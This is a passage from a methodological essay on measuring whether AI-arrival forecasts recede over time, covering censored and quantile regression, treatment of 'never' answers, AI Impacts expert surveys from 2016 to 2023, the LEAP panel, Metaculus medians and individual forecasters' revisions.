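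AI Impacts coded the MIRI collection in a way that suits methods for censored data, which can use predictions that give only an earliest or a latest date. Of the 65 predictions, 59 have a "minimum probable year", so a line fitted to those years omits six predictions, presumably all from people who said only when AI would not arrive.

#### Logarithms

Another option is to keep every date and fit a line to the logarithm of the horizon:

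log(F − t) = α + βt

On this scale, equal ratios count as equal distances, so a 1,000-year forecast is as far above a 30-year forecast as an 11-month forecast is below it. The line also can't put AI's arrival before the statement year. If β is 0, the typical horizon stays constant, as Platt's law requires. In the three-forecaster example, β is 0 and the typical horizon is 29 years, the geometric mean of 10, 25 and 100.

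Taking logarithms of the horizons greatly reduces the influence of the 3012 forecast. In the stand-in for MIRI's data, that forecast raised the least-squares slope by 0.86, but on the logarithmic scale it makes the typical horizon grow by only about 0.3% a year, or a tenth of a year per year for a thirty-year horizon.

Taking logarithms can turn very short forecasts into outliers, and a horizon of zero has no logarithm. Forecasts that keep naming the same date don't form a straight line, because the logarithm of the horizon falls faster and faster as that date approaches. Taking logarithms also doesn't recover late forecasts that have already been deleted. After the cut at 2100, the typical horizon in the example shrinks from 34 years in 1960 to 19 in 2020.

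#### Quantile regression

Quantile regression fits a separate line for each percentile of the forecasts, so it can show whether early and late forecasters are moving in the same way, which a single line can't. The median line is the least-absolute-deviations fit. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) explains that the other lines weight errors above and below the line differently. For the 75th percentile, a forecast above the line counts three times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the line up until about a quarter of the forecasts are above it. This line tracks the 75th percentile of people's dates, not the year by which one person gives advanced AI a 75% chance of arriving.

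In the full example, the lines for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 10, 25 and 100 years ahead, and all have a slope of 1. After the cut at 2100, the first two don't change. The third falls from 100 years ahead in 1960 to 25 years ahead in 2020, and its slope becomes −0.25. This happens because the analyst deleted the last two sceptical forecasts, but it would make it look as if the most sceptical forecasters were moving their date earlier.

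Quantile regression works well with censored answers because each point's effect on the fit depends only on which side of the line it lies, as *An Adapted Loss Function for Censored Quantile Regression* (2017) explains. If the median line stays below 2100, the analyst can use an answer of "after 2100" without knowing the exact year. When the limit does affect a percentile, an estimator that James Powell introduced in the 1980s can still help. According to *Censored Quantile Regression with Many Controls* (2023), it is equivalent, in large samples, to an ordinary quantile fit on the cases whose percentile the limit doesn't affect. In the example, those are the forecasts from 1960 to 2000, and they give the 75th percentile its correct slope of 1. Extending that line to 2020 assumes that the sceptics kept to the same pattern.

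In MIRI's collection, the 75th percentile is probably close to the 2100 cutoff. Just over a fifth of the forecasts were for dates more than 75 years away, so slightly less than a quarter of those made in recent years may fall after 2100. Among forecasts made since 2000 by people outside AI and futurism, the median date was 2101, so a cutoff at 2100 would hide even the median.

### Models that assume a bell curve

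The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, uses the late answers to estimate the average date as well as the median. *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) quotes Tobin's description of it as a "hybrid of probit analysis and multiple regression". It chooses the line and the spread σ that make the observed answers most probable, assuming that forecasts follow a bell curve around the line. For a dated forecast, it uses the height of the curve at that date. For an answer of "after 2100", it uses the area under the curve beyond the limit, which is

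1 − Φ((2100 − a − bt)/σ)

where Φ is the area to the left of a point under the standard normal curve. In the example, the Tobit slope is 1.04 and the horizon in 2020 is 47 years, close to the true values of 1 and 45. The result would be the same if the two late forecasters had said "in a thousand years", because the model never sees their dates.

The good result is partly luck. The fitted bell curve implies that the two hidden forecasts are about 111 and 103 years ahead, when both are really 100. But a bell curve with an average horizon of 45 years and a standard deviation of 40 also puts 13% of forecasts before the year they were made, which is impossible. Chay and Powell (2001), in *Semiparametric Censored Regression Models*, warn that such methods are valid only if the assumed error distribution is correct, and they review alternatives that don't require one. The Tobit model also assumes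 that the spread is the same in every year, but the early forecasts in MIRI's collection are much closer together than the later ones. Fitting the model to the logarithm of the horizon would at least rule out forecasts dated before they were made.

If the late answers are missing altogether, the analyst needs a truncated regression instead. It divides the height of the bell curve at each remaining forecast by the area under the curve below the limit, Φ((2100 − a − bt)/σ), to account for the missing forecasts. The result depends much more on the assumption that forecasts follow a bell curve, because the analyst no longer knows how many people gave late answers.

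Seaman and colleagues explain that when data are truncated, so that no one in the sample could have waited longer than a certain time, the share of the population who wait longer could be anything from 0 to 100%. A curve may fit the observed waits perfectly and still be wrong about the longer ones, particularly if there are two groups, such as most COVID-19 patients and a few who survive for a long time on ventilators. AI forecasters may well form two such groups, with most expecting AI within decades and a minority expecting it in centuries.

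Seaman and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't assume a bell curve. To estimate how common a long delay is, it uses only people who could have had a delay that long and still appeared in the sample. In the example, a hundred-year forecast made after 2000 would be cut off, so the method uses only the 15 forecasts made by then. Five of them had a hundred-year horizon, which gives the correct share of one third. Counting every surviving forecast would give 5 of 19. But the method assumes that the mix of horizons stays the same over time, which is what a test of Platt's law is supposed to check.

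MIRI's collection was incomplete even before Barnett cut it, because many sceptics never published a date. Kouridakis and colleagues' algorithm can recover a regression line even when the analyst doesn't know which outcomes are missing. It requires a reasonable share of cases to remain, the errors to be normally distributed, and the same range of outcomes to be missing throughout. The last condition probably fails here, because early sceptics rarely named distant dates and later ones sometimes did.

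### People who answer "never"

Someone who thinks AI will never arrive has no forecast year, so least squares can't include her. Analysts sometimes enter a distant date such as 9999, but then the slope depends almost entirely on that arbitrary number. Leaving her out also truncates the data. If the two late forecasters in 2010 and 2020 had said "never", deleting them would leave the same 19 forecasts as the cut at 2100, and the slope would again be 0.56.

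A median can include "never" by counting it as later than every date. In the example, the median horizon is still 25 years if every hundred-year forecaster says "never" instead. If more than half of the forecasters say "never", the median is also "never", which accurately describes what they think, though no line can represent it.

This treatment also removes the bias that arose when sceptics began to name dates. A sceptic who said "never" in 1965 and one who said "in 300 years" in 2010 both count as "after 2100". The entries that Armstrong and Sotala left out because they had no date may contain enough arguments that AI is impossible to change the result. Someone would have to reread them, because a philosopher who argues that a machine can't truly think has not necessarily forecast that it will never do a person's job.

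The Tobit model handles "never" less well because it treats the answer as an ordinary date beyond the limit. Greene describes the same difficulty with unemployment. A survey may end while some people are still out of work, and researchers usually assume that those people would eventually have found jobs, which may not be true. A "split population" model separately estimates how many people will ever find work and how long those people take to find it. For AI forecasts, the equivalent is to report the percentage who say "never" alongside the dates everyone else gives. If that percentage fell from 40% to 10% while the dated forecasts moved ten years later, reporting only the later dates would be misleading.

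A forecaster who answers "don't know" hasn't placed the date before or after 2100, so counting that answer as "never" would make forecasters look more sceptical than they are.

### A test specified in advance

With so many defensible methods, an analyst who tries several and reports one can support either side. Writing the plan before looking at the results prevents this. A plan for testing Platt's law on public predictions could be as follows:

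| Decision | Main analysis | Alternatives to report |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that matches people across cognitive tasks; exclude dates for hardware alone | Include weaker and stronger milestones |
| Coding | The forecaster's median if stated; otherwise the range of dates that the words allow | Midpoints of ranges; outer limits |
| Estimator | Median regression of forecast year on statement year | Least squares; regression on the log horizon; 25th and 75th percentiles |
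| Late answers | Record as "after 2100" | Use exact dates where they exist |
| "Never" | Record as "after 2100" | Leave out, and report the percentage by decade |

The plan should also define how to interpret the 95% confidence interval for the slope. If the interval includes 1 and excludes 0, the data favour Platt's law over a fixed date. If it includes 0 and excludes 1, they favour a fixed date, and if it includes both, the test is inconclusive. An interval around 0.5 that excludes both would mean that the forecast date is moving later, but more slowly than time passes, so AI is still getting nearer. Since forecasters influence one another, the interval should be calculated by resampling groups of associates instead of individuals.

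Under the plan, the analyst publishes the slope for every combination of choices, including the awkward ones. For the invented example, part of that list would be:

| Method | Slope | Typical horizon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all dates | 1 | 45 |
| Least squares, forecasts after 2100 deleted | 0.56 | 25 |
| Least squares, late forecasts entered as 2100 | 0.90 | 41 |
| Tobit, late forecasts censored | 1.04 | 47 |
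| Median regression, late forecasts censored | 1 | 25 |
| Log horizon, all dates | 1 | 29 |

The horizon depends on what "typical" means, but the slope is close to 1 in every row of this list except the one with deleted forecasts. Claiming that the date was receding by only about half a year per year would require justifying the deletion.

Nobody can now write a truly blind plan for analyzing MIRI's predictions, because AI Impacts published its version in 2015 and people who have seen the graphs can guess which way each choice will move the slope. Predictions made since then would be a fairer test, but they cover a short period. If they scatter around the line by fifty years, as in the earlier calculation, it would take about 1,200 independent forecasts spread over ten years to bring the slope's standard error down to 0.5.

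## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach sceptics who are missing from MIRI's collection of public predictions, and all respondents forecast the same milestone. Researchers usually summarise the answers with a median or something close to it, which a few extreme dates barely affect. The most useful surveys are the ones AI Impacts has repeated since 2016 with nearly identical questions. In these, the forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year.

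### A survey from 1972

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the 1972 survey in which 42% of computer scientists expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years. Most did not expect them by 2014, so the median answer was between 2014 and 2022, or 42 to 50 years ahead. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents put a stricter milestone 45 years ahead. Between the two surveys, the predicted date moved later by 0.9 to 1.1 years per calendar year, which fits Platt's law except that the horizon is about 45 years, not thirty. But if the 1972 survey is compared with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the horizon was 24 years, the date moved later by only 0.5 to 0.65 years per calendar year. Two surveys of different people with different questions can't establish a trend. Still, they suggest that the typical researcher's date moved later over those decades, and this evidence doesn't depend on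 a handful of early optimists.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts and its collaborators invite every researcher they can contact who has published at leading AI conferences. They ask about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, they ask respondents to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

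*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare all three. The dates below are the years by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance, with the number of people who answered each question in brackets:

| Year | Authors invited | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
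|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) |
| 2022 | Half of those at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML and four other venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) |

The slope depends on the interval, the milestone and the percentile:

| Interval | HLMI, 50% | HLMI, 10% | Full automation, 50% | Full automation, 10% |
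|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 2022 to 2023 | −13 | −2 | −48 | −13 |
| 2016 to 2023 | −2 | 0.3 | −3.1 | 0.1 |

Someone writing in 2022 could have reported either that the median date for full automation was receding more than four times as fast as Platt's law predicts, or that the median date for HLMI wasn't receding at all. In the 2023 survey, both medians were earlier than in 2016, but both 10% dates were still slightly later. The slopes for 2022 to 2023 are exaggerated because they treat the surveys as one year apart when the gap was fourteen months. The corrected slopes are about −11 for HLMI and −41 for full automation.

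The median forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, but even that suggests researchers had become more optimistic about how soon HLMI would arrive. The combined 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, which implies about a 7% chance before 2022 by linear interpolation. Because HLMI had not arrived by then, ruling out those years would have moved the median roughly three years later, but it moved one year earlier.

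The fall in 2023 is too large to be sampling error. Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers, among people who had to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI. The trimmed mean fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The 2023 survey added four venues, but the answers from NeurIPS and ICML respondents were very similar to those of the whole sample.

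OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which may explain much of the change. However, respondents revised their forecasts for specific tasks far less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average date moved only one year earlier. Recent progress seems to have changed researchers' views about when advanced AI will arrive more than their views about the steps towards it.

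AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Its *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so the published series has only three surveys.

### The claim that survey forecasts had moved later

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They knew of 19 surveys about when human-level AI would arrive, and wrote that since 2016 "the forecasts have shifted farther into the future". Most of the surveys' dates had fallen between 2035 and 2050, while most of those since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. The paper appeared in June 2022, before AI Impacts had published its second survey.

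The statement fairly describes that collection, but the people surveyed had changed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, whereas AI Impacts' respondents came from general machine-learning conferences.

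*Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that the conference they attended had a significant effect on every forecast. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain. If early surveys include more people like them and later surveys include more of the rest of the field, the forecast date will appear to move later.

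Zhang and colleagues also ran their own survey in 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, received 524 responses (20%) and used 296 of them. The aggregate forecast for human-level AI was 2060. The same analysis of the 2016 answers gave 2058. They found no significant difference and described expert opinion as stable.

But they had changed the question, asking their new respondents when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, instead of every task. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says such changes make much of their data not directly comparable with the surveys of 2016 and 2022. Leaving out the remaining tasks could make the forecast date decades earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and an even chance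 of 99% within 50 years. If the easier milestone in 2019 got the same date as the harder one in 2016, researchers may have come to expect slower progress.

A smaller part of the study supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, or about four years later for each year that passed. With so few people, the change wasn't statistically significant. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which used the original definition with new respondents, the forecast was 2060. Researchers may have moved their forecasts later by 2019 and earlier again by 2022, but the whole rise to 2076 could also have been due to chance.

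### From individual answers to one date

AI Impacts' headline dates are the years in which researchers' average probability reaches 50%, not the median researcher's answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The others see three time spans (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for full automation) and estimate a probability for each. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then average everyone's probabilities for each future year.

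This method limits the effect of extreme dates, much as a median does. One person among 1,714 can change the average probability in any year by at most 0.06 percentage points, whether that person's date is 2200 or 3012. A mean of the raw answers has no such limit. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years.

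The huge mean comes from people who answered "never". Grace and colleagues entered each "never" as 100 million years, and found that the exact number did not affect the result. A mean of 784,000 years implies that about 0.8% of answers were "never", or three people out of roughly 390. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean was only 1,310 years, so apparently nobody answered "never". Such answers therefore hardly influence these surveys.

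The low count may understate how many researchers doubt that full automation will ever be possible. The half of the sample given fixed years couldn't answer "never", and their median estimate was only a 10% chance of full automation within fifty years. As Zhang and colleagues note, a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so the analysts' curve implies a date by which each of these people would put the chance at 50%, even though they never stated one. The published date of 2116 is 93 years after the survey, far beyond the last year this half of the sample had to consider.

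#### Curves and averages

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski found one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, but this barely changed the combined forecast.

The choice of average matters more. Adamczewski used the median of everyone's probabilities in each year instead of the mean, and gave the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight. The table compares his forecast with his reconstruction of the original method, which gives a slightly earlier date for full automation than the published one:

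| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for full automation is unstable because the average probability rises so slowly. It gains one percentage point every two years between 2051 and 2110, then one every 24 years until 2843. A small change in opinion near the middle of the curve can therefore move the 50% date by decades. Adamczewski found that respondents were sharply divided about full automation by 2080 or 2100, with one large group giving it almost no chance and another considering it almost certain. If a few people in a hundred moved from one group to the other, the combined date could change a lot even if everyone else's forecast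 stayed the same.

Sampling error has the same effect. Only 97 people answered this question in 2016. If their probabilities for a given year had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average would have a standard error of about four points. On the 2023 curve, a four-point difference shifts the date by eight years in the steeper part and could shift it by several decades in the flatter part. Chance could easily account for the change from 2138 to 2164, the only large shift towards later dates in AI Impacts' series.

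Small choices in the analysis also matter when the date has barely moved. Zhang and colleagues combined the curves by taking the medians of their parameters, which moved the 2016 survey's date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after changing its code and data cleaning. The change between the two surveys was no larger than either of these adjustments.

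### How much the wording matters

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked when HLMI would reach a given probability gave it a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked for its probability by a given year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents received a version at random, so the gap must come from the wording, and nobody knows which version is closer to what researchers believe.

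AI Impacts can still measure change because each survey uses both versions of the question and weights them equally. Even the later of the two 2023 results was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But comparing a survey that used only fixed years with one that used only fixed probabilities could produce an apparent change of 17 years even if nobody had changed their mind.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a far larger difference. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 respondents put full automation of labour 69 years later than HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Because the gap varies, using the same wording each time doesn't guarantee that the effect of the wording cancels out when surveys are compared.

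Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. The full-automation question comes after several about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may bring practical obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also think about when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, when they describe the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment.

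People who cite the survey usually give the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 results and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave the dates for both milestones, and the rest gave neither. This affects the argument about receding forecasts because the HLMI date did not move later between 2016 and 2022, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later.

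### Surveys and panels since 2025

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. They found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over the previous five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

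The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and interpolating linearly between the two gives a date of about 2057.

LEAP's question is too different from AI Impacts' to add to the same series. Combining them would give a slope of exactly 1 from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2050 in 2026, or more than 3 with 2057. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, requires AI to do 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, and allows it to cost up to five times as much as a person. These conditions make the milestone easier to reach than HLMI. On the other hand, AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals, and a majority of the panel must agree that it has done so, which could take years longer.

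LEAP's advantage is that it can ask the same people again. The first question it repeated was about AI's effect on society by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the deadline is fixed, the expected impact should fall as time passes without great changes, so these increases suggest that recent progress raised both groups' expectations. The panel hasn't yet repeated its question about the date of AGI.

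People who choose to take part in AI forecasting surveys can give very different dates. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey with 421 respondents that was open from November 2024 to January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives their median date for HLMI as 2030. The survey defined HLMI only as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Both this narrower definition and the respondents' interest in AI probably made the date earlier.

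Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. People who make similar short-term forecasts can still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, so accuracy on the 2025 questions doesn't show whether 2030 is a better forecast than a later date.

The short-term forecasts that have come due mostly underestimated progress, whereas critics of AI forecasts expect them to overestimate it. LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. Todd's *Recent AI progress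 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with eighteen months of progress and finds that AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters and the general public but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

### What three surveys can test

If Platt's law had held since 2016, the date for HLMI would have been 2067 in the 2022 survey and 2068 in the 2023 survey. The actual dates were 2060 and 2047, which are 7 and 21 years earlier. Sampling error might explain the 7-year gap but not the 21-year gap, so these surveys rule out a steadily receding date for HLMI between 2016 and 2023.

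The surveys are much weaker evidence about any longer trend. A least-squares line through the three HLMI dates has a slope of −1.4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −21 to 18. That range includes a fixed date (a slope of 0), Platt's law (a slope of 1) and almost any other plausible trend. Surveying more researchers in each year would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only three dates, with a sudden change between the last two. Later surveys could make the trend look much steeper if they repeat the 2023 change, or reverse it if progress is disappointing for a decade.

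The surveys also can't show how individuals revise their forecasts. In 2023, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it since the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between time in the field and the forecast for HLMI, which makes it less likely that newcomers alone caused the change. But the average could stay the same if established researchers kept postponing their dates while newcomers started with earlier ones. The 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues questioned twice postponed their combined date by 14 years, while the date from successive samples of the profession moved by only two.

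## Forecasters followed over time

Different researchers answered almost the same question in each survey. Following one question or one person for years tests more directly whether forecasts move later. The milestone and the forecaster stay nearly the same, so a later date is more likely to reflect a change of mind. Questions that stay open on forecasting websites come close to providing this test, as do the dated statements of people who have forecast AI more than once.

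### The date on Metaculus

The longest record comes from Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. In August 2020 Matthew Barnett, who later fitted lines to MIRI's collection, opened *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To count, the system must have been tested and publicly announced. According to Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI*, it must pass a long Turing test against determined questioners, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on separate tests of knowledge and programming. A companion question covers the first "weakly general" system, with easier conditions.

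These conditions don't match most people's idea of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls them too strict, because they require robotics, which lags behind other parts of AI, and also too lax, because a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. But forecasts that all use the same flawed definition can still show whether the expected date is moving.

| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | Horizon in years |
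|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| March 2023 | About 2033 | 10 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |

The Metaculus median moved forty years earlier between 2020 and early 2025, then moved later for most of 2025. 80,000 Hours puts it at 2033 in February 2026, two years later than it was in February 2025. The shift is closer to three years if measured from April 2030, the median Metaculus showed in February 2025. By 15 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the page, the median was moving earlier again. The latest median on Metaculus is 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

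Over the whole period the slope is between −6 and −7, so the median date moved more than six years earlier for each year that passed. If the fifty-year horizon of 2020 had stayed constant, the median would now be about 2076. The slope varies widely over shorter periods. It is about −9 from 2020 to February 2025, and about 5 from then until October 2025. Someone who looked only at those last months would have concluded that the date was moving later five times as fast as Platt's law predicts.

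The median would have risen somewhat even if the crowd had received no bad news about AI progress. In February 2025 the crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026. If that probability was spread evenly over the twenty months, about 10% of it fell before October 2025. Once those months had passed without general AI, the new median should have been the date by which the crowd had originally put the chance of arrival at 55%. Interpolating between the crowd's original median and its 75% date of April 2038 gives a date near the end of 2031. The passage of time alone could therefore account for about a year and a half of the median's three-and-a-half-year rise. This estimate is rough, since few people can have expected general AI within weeks, but it suggests that the crowd's view of AI progress worsened much less than the change in the median implies.

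The Decoder reported in July 2023 that the crowd on the weak question expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had predicted in early 2020. The median was a little over two years away in March 2023 and still almost two years away in October 2025, when it was August 2027. The slope between those two dates was roughly 0.9, so for two and a half years this forecast nearly followed Platt's law, with a horizon of two years instead of thirty. The date then barely moved, and in the second half of 2026 it was 3 September 2027, about a year ahead.

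The wording may have contributed to this. A system doesn't count until someone has tested it against the conditions and announced the result, and nobody has to do that as soon as a capable enough system exists. If testing always lags, the forecast date can slip even if the technology arrives roughly on time.

### Fitting lines to the series

Chris Leong (2023) drew attention to both questions in a forum post on 24 March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. In the comments, one reader plotted the general AI series and fitted a straight line to it, using code by Rylan Schaeffer. The forecast date was moving 5.5 years earlier per year. When the reader extended the line, the forecast date met the date of the forecast itself on 9 October 2025. With an earlier download of the data, the slope had been −6.5 and the two dates had met four months sooner.

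Another commenter saw an upside-down V in the graph. The date had drifted later throughout 2021, then "drop[ped] over like a stone" in 2022 and 2023. A single line averages the two movements and describes neither, so the first commenter fitted a new line to the forecasts from 2022 onwards. On this line, the date moved 16 years earlier per year. Extended in the same way, it put the arrival of AGI at Halloween 2023, about seven months away.

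The second line, which has the less plausible conclusion, fitted the latest data better. The horizon on the first line shrinks by 6.5 years a year and reaches zero two and a half years after March 2023, so in that month it was about 16 years, although the crowd's median was only 10 years away. The horizon on the second line shrinks by 17 years a year and reaches zero after 0.6 years, so it was about 10 years, which matches the median. But matching the current median is not evidence that the rate of change will last. Over the next two years the median moved only about three years earlier, or roughly 1.5 years earlier per year. In October 2025, when AGI would have arrived according to the first line, the median was October 2033.

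A third reading in the same discussion was that the crowd had made one steep revision in early 2022, and that the date had been roughly flat since, with a lot of noise. A straight line can turn a single revision like that into a steady trend. Suppose that a crowd says 2055 throughout 2021, changes its mind on New Year's Day, and says 2040 throughout 2022:

| Period fitted | Slope |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | −11 |
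| 2020–2023, with the same two dates | −6 |
| 2022 onwards | 0 |

The forecast date changes on only one day, yet the first line still reaches the present in early 2024. Adding a year of unchanged forecasts at each end halves the slope, and starting after the revision reduces it to zero. The usual remedy is to fit separate lines before and after the break, but the commenters couldn't agree on when the break happened. One placed it in December 2021 and was puzzled, because the striking results he could think of came out in February 2022 or later. Another thought the series was too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 were later than those from late 2021.

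Daily data make such fits look more certain than they are, just as copied forecasts do. A median recorded every day for two years gives more than 700 points, but each day's median is calculated from almost the same forecasts as the previous day's.

### Who makes up the crowd

Different people have answered the same question over time. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so on a question with n forecasters, about √n new forecasts can change the median substantially. When 298 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, about 18 new forecasts could have shifted the median that much. It once moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week.

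The question had 1,499 forecasters by February 2025 and about 1,800 by October. The roughly 300 newcomers far outnumber the 39 or so needed to move the median, so the rise in 2025 could in principle have happened without any earlier forecaster changing their mind. Only the individual forecast histories could show how much of the rise came from newcomers.

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, and other groups given the same definition of AGI have answered very differently. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while the Metaculus crowd gave 50% by 2040. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030 in its 2023 forecast, which was considerably earlier than its 2022 forecast. If the Metaculus crowd came to resemble Samotsvety more and the superforecasters less,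 its median could move decades earlier even if no individual changed their forecast.

Different people also answer different questions on Metaculus. A group of 357 forecasters expects superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding those 28 months to the 1,800 forecasters' date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, but a superintelligent system should meet the conditions for general AI, so it shouldn't arrive before general AI does. Commenters on Leong's post noticed the same kind of inconsistency in 2023.

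### The AI Futures Project

Following individual forecasters avoids the problem that the members of a crowd change over time. The most complete records come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who have published their revisions and the reasons for them. They are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In the following table, a forecast that names only a year counts as the middle of that year. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

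| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | December 2022: 2027 | January 2025: 2027 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | January 2025: 2027 | January 2026: December 2030 | 3.5 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | January 2026: late 2029 | August 2026: November 2027 | −3.5 |
| Lifland | AGI | January 2024: 2038 | April 2025: 2031 | −5.6 |
| Lifland | AGI | April 2025: 2031 | January 2026: January 2035 | 4.5 |
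| Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2026: early 2032 | August 2026: January 2030 | −3.5 |

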